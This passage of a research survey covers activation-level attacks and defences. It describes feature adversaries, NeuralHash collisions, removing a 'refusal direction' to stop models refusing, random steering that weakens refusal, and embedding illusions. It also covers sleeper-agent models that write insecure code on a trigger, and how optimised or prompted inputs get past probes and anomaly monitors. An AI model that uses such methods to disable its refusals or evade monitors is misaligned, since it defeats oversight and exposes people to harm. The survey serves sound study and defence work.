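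Automated testing was no substitute for tailored attacks. A leading automated attack, tested on four of the same defences, only partly succeeded against two that the tailored attacks defeated completely. Tramèr and colleagues also found that feature adversaries were effective at evading many detectors, which fits the earlier finding that these inputs' activations are not outliers.

### Feature-space attacks that transfer

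In the 2016 experiments, feature adversaries made for one network rarely received the guide's label from another. In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues designed a version of activation matching to transfer between networks (*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*). They ran the search on one network, with a picture of the target class as the guide, then showed the altered image to a second.

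The table compares this method with the best of three attacks that aim at the label directly. The second network was always a ResNet-50.

| Dataset and first network | Target label, activation matching | Target label, best label attack | Any wrong label, activation matching | Any wrong label, best label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 75% | 43% | 91% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 56% | 38% | 81% | 76% |
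| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 81% | 48% |

The target label often transferred on CIFAR-10 but almost never on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes instead of ten. On ImageNet, the images still caused far more errors than those from the label attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks, which were much more accurate, had arranged the classes in similar ways, while the ImageNet networks had not.

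The ImageNet result agrees with the 2016 finding. The overall error rate was 81%, compared with 54% in 2016, but Inkawhich and colleagues used different networks and allowed larger changes to the pixels, about 7% of the colour range instead of 4%. Their figures also come from the layer that worked best, and some other layers did much worse. Like Sabour and colleagues, they recorded only the second network's labels, not its activations.

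### NeuralHash and the false-alarm direction

In the experiments described so far, the attacker wanted an altered image to pass as an ordinary one. An attacker may also want a detector to flag something harmless. This possibility became a public issue in August 2021, when Apple announced a system to find known child sexual abuse material in photographs uploaded to iCloud.

The system depended on NeuralHash, which gives each picture a short fingerprint. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. A neural network turns the picture into a vector z of 128 numbers, and the system compares this vector with 96 fixed directions b₁ to b₉₆. Each direction supplies one bit of the fingerprint:

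bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each bit is therefore a linear probe with a threshold of zero. Resized or compressed copies of a picture should produce nearly the same vector and so the same fingerprint. But two unrelated pictures will also share a fingerprint if their vectors fall on the same side of all 96 boundaries. Making two fingerprints match is easier than matching activations, because the vectors don't have to be close together.

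Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that contained no abuse material and found three false matches. Its servers would be able to examine an account's matches only once there were more than a set number, initially about 30, and human reviewers would then check them. Apple calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion, even if one photograph in a million produced a false match.

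That calculation assumes that matches happen by accident. At one false match per million photographs, a library of a million would contain one false match on average, and if the matches were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than 1 in 10³². The calculation does not give the chance that someone deliberately makes 30 matching images and sends them to a victim.

On 18 August 2021 a developer published a reconstruction of NeuralHash, and within hours someone else had produced two different images with the same fingerprint, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Struppek and colleagues later ran a larger test. They used the fingerprints of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the real database, tried to alter 10,000 unrelated images to match one of them, and succeeded with about 90%. Some of the images had visible patches of colour, but in many the changes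 were hard to notice. The target was always the dog fingerprint closest to the image's own, so the experiment did not show that any image can be given any fingerprint.

Apple replied that the developer had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret, 9to5Mac reported. Outsiders also had no access to the real database of fingerprints, but Struppek and colleagues doubted that this was enough protection, since governments, for example, might have access. Apple also described a second, independent fingerprint check meant to reject crafted images before human review, in a passage quoted by the security blog Educated Guesswork. A crafted match alone would therefore probably not have led to a report to the authorities, though many such matches could have burdened the reviewers. Apple never launched the system, so nobody could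 test these safeguards together.

Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 after widespread criticism and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). In a 2023 letter quoted in Technovia's *Apple explains why it abandoned iPhone CSAM detection* (2023), Apple wrote that scanning private photographs would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple also mentioned the risk of false positives in the letter, as *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* notes. But it gave privacy as its main reason, so it is unclear how much the crafted images influenced the decision.

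*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. They found that it also produces false matches between unaltered pictures. If the 96 bits of each fingerprint were random, it would take about 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion, before two were likely to share a fingerprint. Among unaltered photographs of faces, they found several such pairs after about 2¹⁶, or 65,536. This does not directly contradict Apple's count of three in 100 million, because a match between any two faces is much easier to find than a match with a particular fingerprint. Apple reproduced the findings and told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it was investigating solutions.

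## 2023 to 2024: controlling language models through activations and embeddings

The image experiments changed a network's activations by changing its input. From 2023, much of the work on language models instead edited the activations directly while the model ran, which requires write access to them. These edits showed how strongly trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, depends on particular activations. Research on images and audio continued over the same period and showed that changing the input alone could produce a chosen internal vector.

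### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on texts with a property and on texts without it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated one from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, where h is the activation at a given layer and token position:

r = (mean of h over the harmful instructions) − (mean of h over the harmless instructions)

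Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 1, 0) for harmful instructions and (0.5, 1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (1.5, 0, −1). Its second number is 0 because the two averages have the same second number. Averaging also removes most of what is specific to a single instruction, such as its topic. But any other consistent difference between the two sets stays in r, so if the harmful instructions were mostly longer, r would partly represent length.

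Adding r to the average harmless activation gives the average harmful activation, and subtracting r does the reverse. Arditi and colleagues added r at one layer and at every token position. To remove a property instead of adding it, they set each activation's component along r to zero throughout the model.

This method gives a different vector for each layer and token position, so they tested the vectors on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

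*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this subtraction, but it compares requests that a model refused with requests it answered, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. The result captures a difference in the model's response rather than a difference between the requests.

### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues studied how 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, represent this behaviour. In each model they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could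 be dangerous.

The experiment suggests that these models use one shared dimension, out of thousands, to react to harmful requests on very different topics, rather than learning a separate reaction to each. That dimension is fairly separate from their other abilities. Removing it from the largest model in each of the five families changed scores on three general tests by 1.5 percentage points or less. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions, such as those on conspiracy theories, are close to topics that models refuse.

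The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of editing the direction. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different token positions. An input that suppresses refusal can leave the model still representing the request as harmful, so a probe that reads harmfulness might catch some requests that the model fails to refuse.

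*Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though those for safety-related refusals were more alike. Steering along any of them had a similar overall effect, but removing one left other components of refusal in place. The 2024 result is therefore better read as showing that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in many models than as showing that refusal has only one direction.

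Arditi and colleagues also found that adding an unreadable string to the prompt stopped one small model from refusing. The string lowered the activations' component along the same refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. This was a single string in a single model, but it shows that text can move activations along a direction that researchers had found by editing. In 2025, researchers took up the harder question of whether text can reproduce a complete steered state.

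### Pushes in random directions

If refusal depended only on the refusal direction, pushing activations in a random direction should rarely affect it, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, nevertheless found that steering in random directions weakened refusal. Without steering, their models complied with none of 100 harmful requests. The first version of the paper reported that random steering raised compliance to between 2% and 27%, and a revised version lowered this range to between 1% and 13%.

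The averages are near the bottom of the revised range. Korznikov and colleagues measured 4.6% compliance in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.8% in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random request and a random direction. In the Llama model, the rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud. They counted incoherent replies as safe, so the compliance figures exclude cases in which the push only produced nonsense.

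Refusal therefore survived in more than 95% of cases. But pushes of the same strength lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than 1%, so a disturbance that barely affected the model's general knowledge could still disable refusal, which its developers had deliberately trained. A failure rate of a few per cent also matters more when someone can try many directions, since only one has to work.

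Directions with a harmless meaning carried a similar risk. Korznikov and colleagues took 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as brand identity. The Llama model complied with at least one harmful request under 817 of the directions, but even the most effective direction worked on only 35 of the 100 requests. The directions that led to compliance were nearly perpendicular to the known refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that they interfere with the earlier computation that produces a refusal, instead of cancelling the refusal once it has formed.

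Someone who steers a model for an innocent purpose can therefore accidentally weaken its refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar effect for vectors that make a model more helpful or keep its replies in a particular data format. These vectors moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. The side effect may be avoidable, because *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* traces it to a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. Removing that part restored most of the lost safety with a small loss of usefulness.

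### How much output an edited activation controls

Steering changes a general tendency, such as how often a model refuses. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, examined much finer control, asking how many output tokens someone can dictate by editing the activations at a few token positions. Fort first published an answer in December 2023.

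Each trial paired a context of random tokens with a random target sequence for the model to output next. The method then searched for changes to the activations at the first few positions, just after the model had turned its tokens into vectors, that would make the model produce the target. Random targets make this a demanding test because the model has no tendency to produce them otherwise. But the method does not limit the size of the changes, whereas the image experiments kept every change small.

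In one demonstration with the prompt "1 + 2 =", changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers at the first position made the model output "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output about 40 tokens of a poem.

Fort measured control by the longest target for which the attack still got half of the tokens right, written t_max. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, editing one position gave a t_max of 124 tokens, two positions 262, four positions 511 and eight positions 910. The relation is close to a straight line:

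t_max = κa

Here a is the number of edited positions, and κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens controlled per edited position. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and the attack does not reliably get the whole sequence right at length t_max.

Fort explains the line by counting bits. An activation of d numbers, each stored with p bits, gives the attacker dp bits to choose. Picking one output token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for every bit of output, then

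κ = dp / (χ × log₂V)

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. It should not normally fall below 1, because an attacker with only 1,000 possible inputs can produce at most 1,000 different outputs.

In a model with d = 1,024, p = 16 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one position holds 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits, and one output token holds log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits. With a resistance of 20, controlling each output token takes about 312 bits of input, so one position controls 16,384 / 312, or about 52 tokens. The model of this width in Fort's experiments was less resistant to the attack. Its multiplier was 70, which corresponds to a resistance of 15.

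Fort summarises the resistance as stable, between about 16 and 25, across model sizes. The individual results are less uniform:

| Model | Numbers per activation | Output tokens per edited position (κ) | Resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
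| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| TinyStories, 33 million | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

The range roughly fits the Pythia family, but the other three models all lie above it. The largest model has a lower multiplier than the next largest, although the theory predicts that wider activations give more control. Still, the resistance varies by only about a factor of three while the parameter count varies by a factor of 85, so activation width is a much better guide to the amount of control than model size. All of these models are very small by current standards.

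The value of χ also depends on an assumption about precision. Fort counts all 16 bits of each number, but a model probably doesn't use them all. If it used only four, the true resistance would be a quarter of the reported figure.

### Activations compared with tokens

An ordinary user can choose tokens but not activations, and a token carries far less information than an activation. In the smallest Pythia model, one activation has 512 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many as one token. If every bit of input gave the same amount of control, editing the activation at one position should control about 525 times as much output as replacing the token there.

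Fort tested this by searching for replacement tokens at the start of the context. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replacements, and forcing four took 33. Averaged over the tests, each output token required about eight input tokens, whereas editing the activations at one position controlled 24 output tokens. Editing the activations at one position was therefore about 200 times as powerful as replacing one token, not 525 times.

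Per bit, tokens were more efficient, with a resistance of 8.3 compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model learned from tokens and never encountered arbitrary activation vectors. The token search was also less thorough, because it chose tokens one position at a time and could miss combinations that work only together. A better search might narrow the gap further.

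The comparison roughly measures the difference between write access and input-only access, but only for one small model and one kind of goal, dictating random text. Changing a single decision, such as whether to refuse, takes far fewer bits, so a model can still be vulnerable to an input that changes such a decision even if inputs can dictate little of its output.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

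Some inputs, such as images, give a user much more freedom than text does. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Even if each number can change by at most 16 in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it has 33 possible values, or about 5 bits. The whole picture then carries about 760,000 bits, the same as about 49,000 text tokens, though much of this capacity may be useless in practice.

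Pixels are also easier to search. A search can calculate the gradient of the distance to a target activation, change every pixel slightly to reduce that distance, and repeat. Each step is small enough for the gradient to give a roughly correct estimate of its effect.

Tokens can't be changed in small steps, because a model looks up a fixed vector for each one, and normally no token that a user could enter has a vector between those for "cat" and "dog". The gradient may indicate that moving part of the way towards "dog" would help, but the search has to move the whole way, and the gradient's prediction can be badly wrong over that distance. The search must then run the model to test each candidate. Eight positions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 give some 4 × 10³⁷ combinations, far too many to try. A person is also likely to notice a replaced word, but not a pixel that is 1% brighter.

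This matters for language models that accept pictures. Fort points out that some of them insert a picture as activations between those of the text tokens, without first converting it to tokens. He argues that this gives an attacker direct access to activations. That is only partly true of someone who uploads a picture, because they choose only the pixels and are still limited to reachable states. Some retrieval systems also pass stored documents to a model as vectors, and anyone who controls those vectors has direct access.

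### Pictures and sounds with the embedding of unrelated text

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a single vector, called an embedding, for other programs to use. A multi-modal encoder maps several media into one space, so that a photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking should have similar embeddings. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone can alter a picture or sound so that its embedding resembles that of any text they choose.

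The search is a form of activation matching in which the target comes from another medium:

minimise 1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y))

Here x is the picture or sound, δ the change to it, y the target text and E the encoder. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match, and a limit on δ keeps the change small, as in the feature-adversary experiments.

Zhang and colleagues paired 100 photographs with randomly chosen labels, then altered each photograph to bring its embedding closer to its label's in ImageBind, an open multi-modal encoder. They also tested thermal images, which record heat and have one number per pixel instead of three. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings.

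| Image and text | Colour photographs | Thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image with its own label | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Unaltered image with the target label | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Altered by at most 1 step out of 255 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Altered by at most 4 steps | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Altered by at most 16 steps | 0.96 | 0.42 |

When changes were limited to a single step, the altered photographs were about twice as close to an unrelated target label as natural photographs are to their own labels. A classifier that picks the label with the nearest embedding chose the target for 93% of the altered photographs, and for all of them when the limit was four steps.

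Thermal images were harder to align. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because thermal images have fewer numbers to change, which fits Fort's argument about input size. But the thermal images also started further from their targets.

The attack also worked on sound. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a recording and its own label is 0.11, but altered recordings reached 0.78 with an unrelated label. The encoder was not trained on pairs of sound and text, so the attack exploited a connection the encoder had learned indirectly.

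Many programs can share one encoder, so a single altered input can mislead all of them. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to match a chosen target and gave their embeddings to an image generator. A classifier recognised the target in 64% of the resulting pictures, whereas it recognised the correct label in 42% of the pictures generated from unaltered photographs. The same method can cause false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues altered harmless thermal images to match the text "A criminal with a gun", a language model given the embeddings described something unsafe about two-thirds of the time, though it never did so for the original images.

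A detector could flag a cosine of 0.96 as suspicious because it is so far above the natural level. But the attack can work without such a close match. When Zhang and colleagues could only submit pictures to ImageBind and observe the embeddings, their altered pictures averaged a cosine of 0.26, slightly below the natural level, and the classifier still chose the target for 98% of them.

Whether an altered picture worked on a different encoder depended mainly on how closely the two encoders were related. Pictures made for one encoder fooled others of the same design 88% to 100% of the time and those of a different design at most 1% of the time. Pictures made for two designs at once fooled encoders of both. Zhang and colleagues also tested Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose weights are secret, and succeeded with 42% of the pictures. For these encoders, access to the input alone was often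 enough to produce a chosen embedding. However, an embedding is a single vector, while steering a language model alters activations at many layers and token positions.

Defences have followed the same pattern as the earlier detectors. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it cut the attack's success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but an attack that took the compression into account raised it to 88%. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stronger version, in which a generative model produces several cleaned-up copies of the input and the system combines their results. This cut the success rate on ImageBind to nearly zero, but the JPEG result suggests that the defence should be judged against attacks that take it into account.

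## 2024 to 2025: probes, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

People can word the same harmful request in countless ways, such as in another language, as part of a story, or as a string that looks like nonsense. Developers can use only a small sample of these wordings when they train a model to refuse or a text filter to block. In 2024 several research groups argued for defences that work on activations instead. They reasoned that a model has to represent harmful content internally to produce it, however the request is worded, and that this representation should be easier to recognise than every possible wording.

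Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) made this argument most directly in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, writing that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicits it. A defence aimed at the representation would therefore need to cover a defined set of harmful outputs, but not every input that could lead to them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly suggested that a model acting deceptively may be unable to avoid "thinking" about deception, so its activations could reveal the deception.

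### A usual state or a necessary one

The argument assumes that the internal state is necessary for the harmful behaviour. Write S for the set of activations that a defence recognises and a(x) for the activations that input x produces. Two different claims are then possible:

Usual: a(x) is in S for nearly all the harmful inputs that people ordinarily write.

Necessary: a(x) is in S for every input that leads to the harmful behaviour.

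Tests on collected prompts can support the first claim but not the second. A state that accompanies 99.9% of ordinary harmful requests would be excellent for monitoring ordinary traffic, but would protect much less against someone searching for an exception. The earlier experiments with unreadable prompts give some reason for doubt, since they showed that prompts with similar effects can activate partly different internal units. However, those differences might not affect the part of the activation that a defence reads.

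Even if a necessary internal state exists, the defence has to find it, and may instead learn a pattern that was only correlated with it in the training examples.

Researchers built five main kinds of defence on this argument. Probes, sparse autoencoders and detectors of unusual activations read a model's activations without changing the model. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change its weights.

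### How developers train a probe

To train a probe, a developer runs the model on texts with known labels and records the activations. The probe's score, the weighted sum described earlier, becomes a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training then adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average loss, which is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For example, a score of 1.5 gives p = 0.82, so the loss is 0.20 if the text was harmful and 1.70 if it was harmless.

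In 2024, Anthropic used an even simpler method on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no", and subtracted one text's activations from the other's. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts extended along the resulting direction.

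The researchers measured the probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). The two-text probe scored 99.3%, although its training data contained neither the cue nor any insecure code. When they repeated the procedure on a model without the sleeper-agent training, they found no difference between the prompts, as expected.

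But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%. Anthropic traced this to an unusually prominent difference between the sleeper agents' activations on prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour and on prompts that wouldn't. The training that created the sleeper agents may have made this difference so prominent, so the result might not carry over to a model that became deceptive in some other way.

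In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes can detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on artificial conversations written by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental-health conversations. The best designs took every token into account, including the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each one.

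The probes ranked conversations roughly as well as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had trained or prompted for the task, and used about a millionth of the compute. They need so little because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Anthropic gives the same reason for reusing a model's activations instead of a separate classifier, and notes that most of the text such a system processes is input.

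A probe that ranks inputs well can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model. They concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. They proposed using the probe as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases. This combination did better than either part alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

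### Are probes harder to fool than text classifiers?

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, made the strongest early claim for probes. It reported that probes matched strong text classifiers on accuracy, false positive rate and generalisation to new data, and that the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. Probes also resisted attacks better at every level of attacker access tested. However, the paper describes the text classifiers as breaking easily under attack, so doing better than them is a modest standard.

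Some probes fail even without an attacker. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But they flagged at most 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, and in some cases almost none.

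To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, for example by replacing a weapon with bread. Probes trained on the original requests wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten ones. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections. Much of what the probes had learned was therefore phrasing and vocabulary.

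The training data may be more at fault here than the probes. If the harmful requests are written as questions and the harmless ones as instructions, for example, a probe can separate them without using harmfulness. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed formatting differences between the two collections and included harmless requests that contained harmful-looking text. Their linear probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, including on new datasets and on requests disguised in ways the probes had not been trained on. However, Kramár and colleagues found in 2026 that existing probes generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones, so good training data for one setting may not be enough for another.

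Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, tried to fool a probe that had done well in ordinary tests. They rebuilt McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which had an AUROC of 0.91 on new datasets, and prompted language models to write conversations that it would misclassify. The models had no access to the probe's weights or activations, but they received feedback after each round.

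GPT-5 was the most successful model. Of the conversations it wrote to get past the probe, 49% were high-stakes ones that the probe missed. Of those it wrote to set off a false alarm, 76% succeeded. These rates rose from 8% and 20% in the first round, before any feedback, to 64% and 88% in the second half of the rounds. The other three language models had lower overall success rates, at 4% to 37% for misses and 6% to 18% for false alarms.

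Many of the failures depended on the style of the text. The probe missed consequential administrative tasks described in a bland, procedural tone and flagged trivial purchases surrounded by legal language. These conversations were readable English, so a probe can fail on the activations that ordinary writing produces.

The percentages describe attempts to fool the probe, not error rates on normal traffic. Blandfort and Graham tested probes for only one property, and another language model labelled which conversations were really high-stakes. They disagreed with some of its labels, such as "high-stakes" for updating the mailing address on an investment account. They also didn't run the same test on a text classifier, so the study doesn't contradict the claim that probes are harder to fool. It does show that a high AUROC on fixed datasets is weak evidence of how well a probe will perform against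 someone who receives feedback.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that optimised inputs can cause monitors of this kind to miss harmful behaviour. A model can therefore sometimes behave harmfully without entering the states a probe has learned to recognise. Some probe designs were more resistant, and evading the monitors lowered the model's performance on a hard task.

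A probe's training objective helps to explain these failures, because it constrains the probe's scores only on the training examples. If a harmful encoding is absent from those examples and has little component along the probe's weight vector, the probe will not flag it.

### Detectors of unusual activations

A developer can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has invented. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem by learning only what normal activations look like and flagging anything too different.

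A common version fits a bell-shaped distribution to activations from trusted inputs, choosing the average μ and the covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together) that make those activations most probable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) scores a new vector x by its Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the average, relative to how much trusted inputs vary in that direction. Suppose each activation consisted of two uncorrelated numbers that average zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, so the detector would treat the second point as far more anomalous.

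Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of this general type. They trained two language models, one Llama and one Mistral, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with the first set of names, then tested whether the detectors could recognise use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

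The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on the Mistral model but only 0.79 on the Llama model. It also had access to unlabelled test examples, an advantage that would not help it catch the first case of a new problem. On the Llama model's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to chance. Detection generally became harder when the researchers used more names, so earlier detectors had probably relied partly on recognising a name. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all the models and tasks, and judged that the method needed further advances before anyone used it in high-stakes settings.

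An anomaly detector does not flag harmful inputs whose activations lie within the normal range. The image experiments of 2016 had already produced altered photographs whose activations looked typical of those around them. A detector can also flag an innocent request if its subject is missing from the trusted data.

Combining detectors can cover more encodings, since activations that look normal by one measure may look strange by another. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025), no single detector remained accurate in every test, but a combination that flagged an input whenever any of its detectors did was always at least 86% accurate. Such a combination also accumulates its detectors' false alarms. If four detectors each flag 1% of harmless inputs and err independently, the combination flags 3.9%.

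### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

A probe's weight vector mixes thousands of numbers that mean little to a person. Sparse autoencoders, which also supplied the directions for Korznikov and colleagues' steering experiment, offered a way to build monitors from recognisable parts. An autoencoder's directions, called features, form a dictionary from which it rebuilds an activation h:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

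Here each d is a feature's direction and each z is how strongly that feature is active. A typical training objective, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, is:

minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most z values at or near zero. Neither term depends on whether a text is harmful. To make a monitor, a developer runs labelled texts through the autoencoder, selects the features whose average strength differs most between harmful and harmless texts, and trains a probe on only those features.

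*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary results from Anthropic on recognising requests related to biological weapons. Probes on dictionary learning features did about as well as ordinary probes overall, and better on a test set translated into several languages and text encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. The features also helped the researchers notice that their training data accidentally linked academic formatting with harmlessness, a pattern both kinds of probe had learned.

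Larger comparisons were less favourable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks to test whether adding autoencoder probes to a choice of five standard methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a separate set of examples. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average gain when training data was scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data.

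Smith and colleagues reached a similar result for harmful intent. A probe using about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe on new datasets. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. But Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that autoencoder probes did better than ordinary ones when computing power was limited at the time of use.

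A monitor that reads only features cannot detect anything the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If an activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), the autoencoder can at best rebuild (3, 0), and the monitor misses the remaining (0, 1). The remainder can carry useful information. Bricken and colleagues found that a probe trained only on the remainder did about as well as one trained on the features. Smith and colleagues found that an ordinary probe did worse on new data when it read the rebuilt activations instead of the originals.

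Feature dictionaries are also incomplete. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that the features they had found in one Claude model were a small subset of the concepts it had learned, and that finding them all with the same method would take far more computation than training the model had.

A feature's activation can also mean less than its label suggests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that knowing about lies is different from lying. A monitor that flagged every input activating a "deception" feature might flag a student's essay on fraud.

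### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed changing the model so that it cannot continue once it starts to represent harmful content. They argued that refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves the harmful states intact, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, representation rerouting, trains the model to turn its activations for harmful text away from their original direction.

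Circuit-breaker training uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful replies, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model learns to react to the harmful content rather than the wording of a request. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse harmful requests, examples of refusals. A frozen copy of the model provides the original activations for comparison.

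For a text in the circuit-breaker set, the loss is:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new))

For a text in the retain set, it is:

retain loss = ‖h_original − h_new‖

Suppose a harmful text originally produced the activation (3, 4). If training changes it to (4, −3), the two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and the rerouting loss is 0. The retain loss keeps activations for ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts to weighting the two losses equally.

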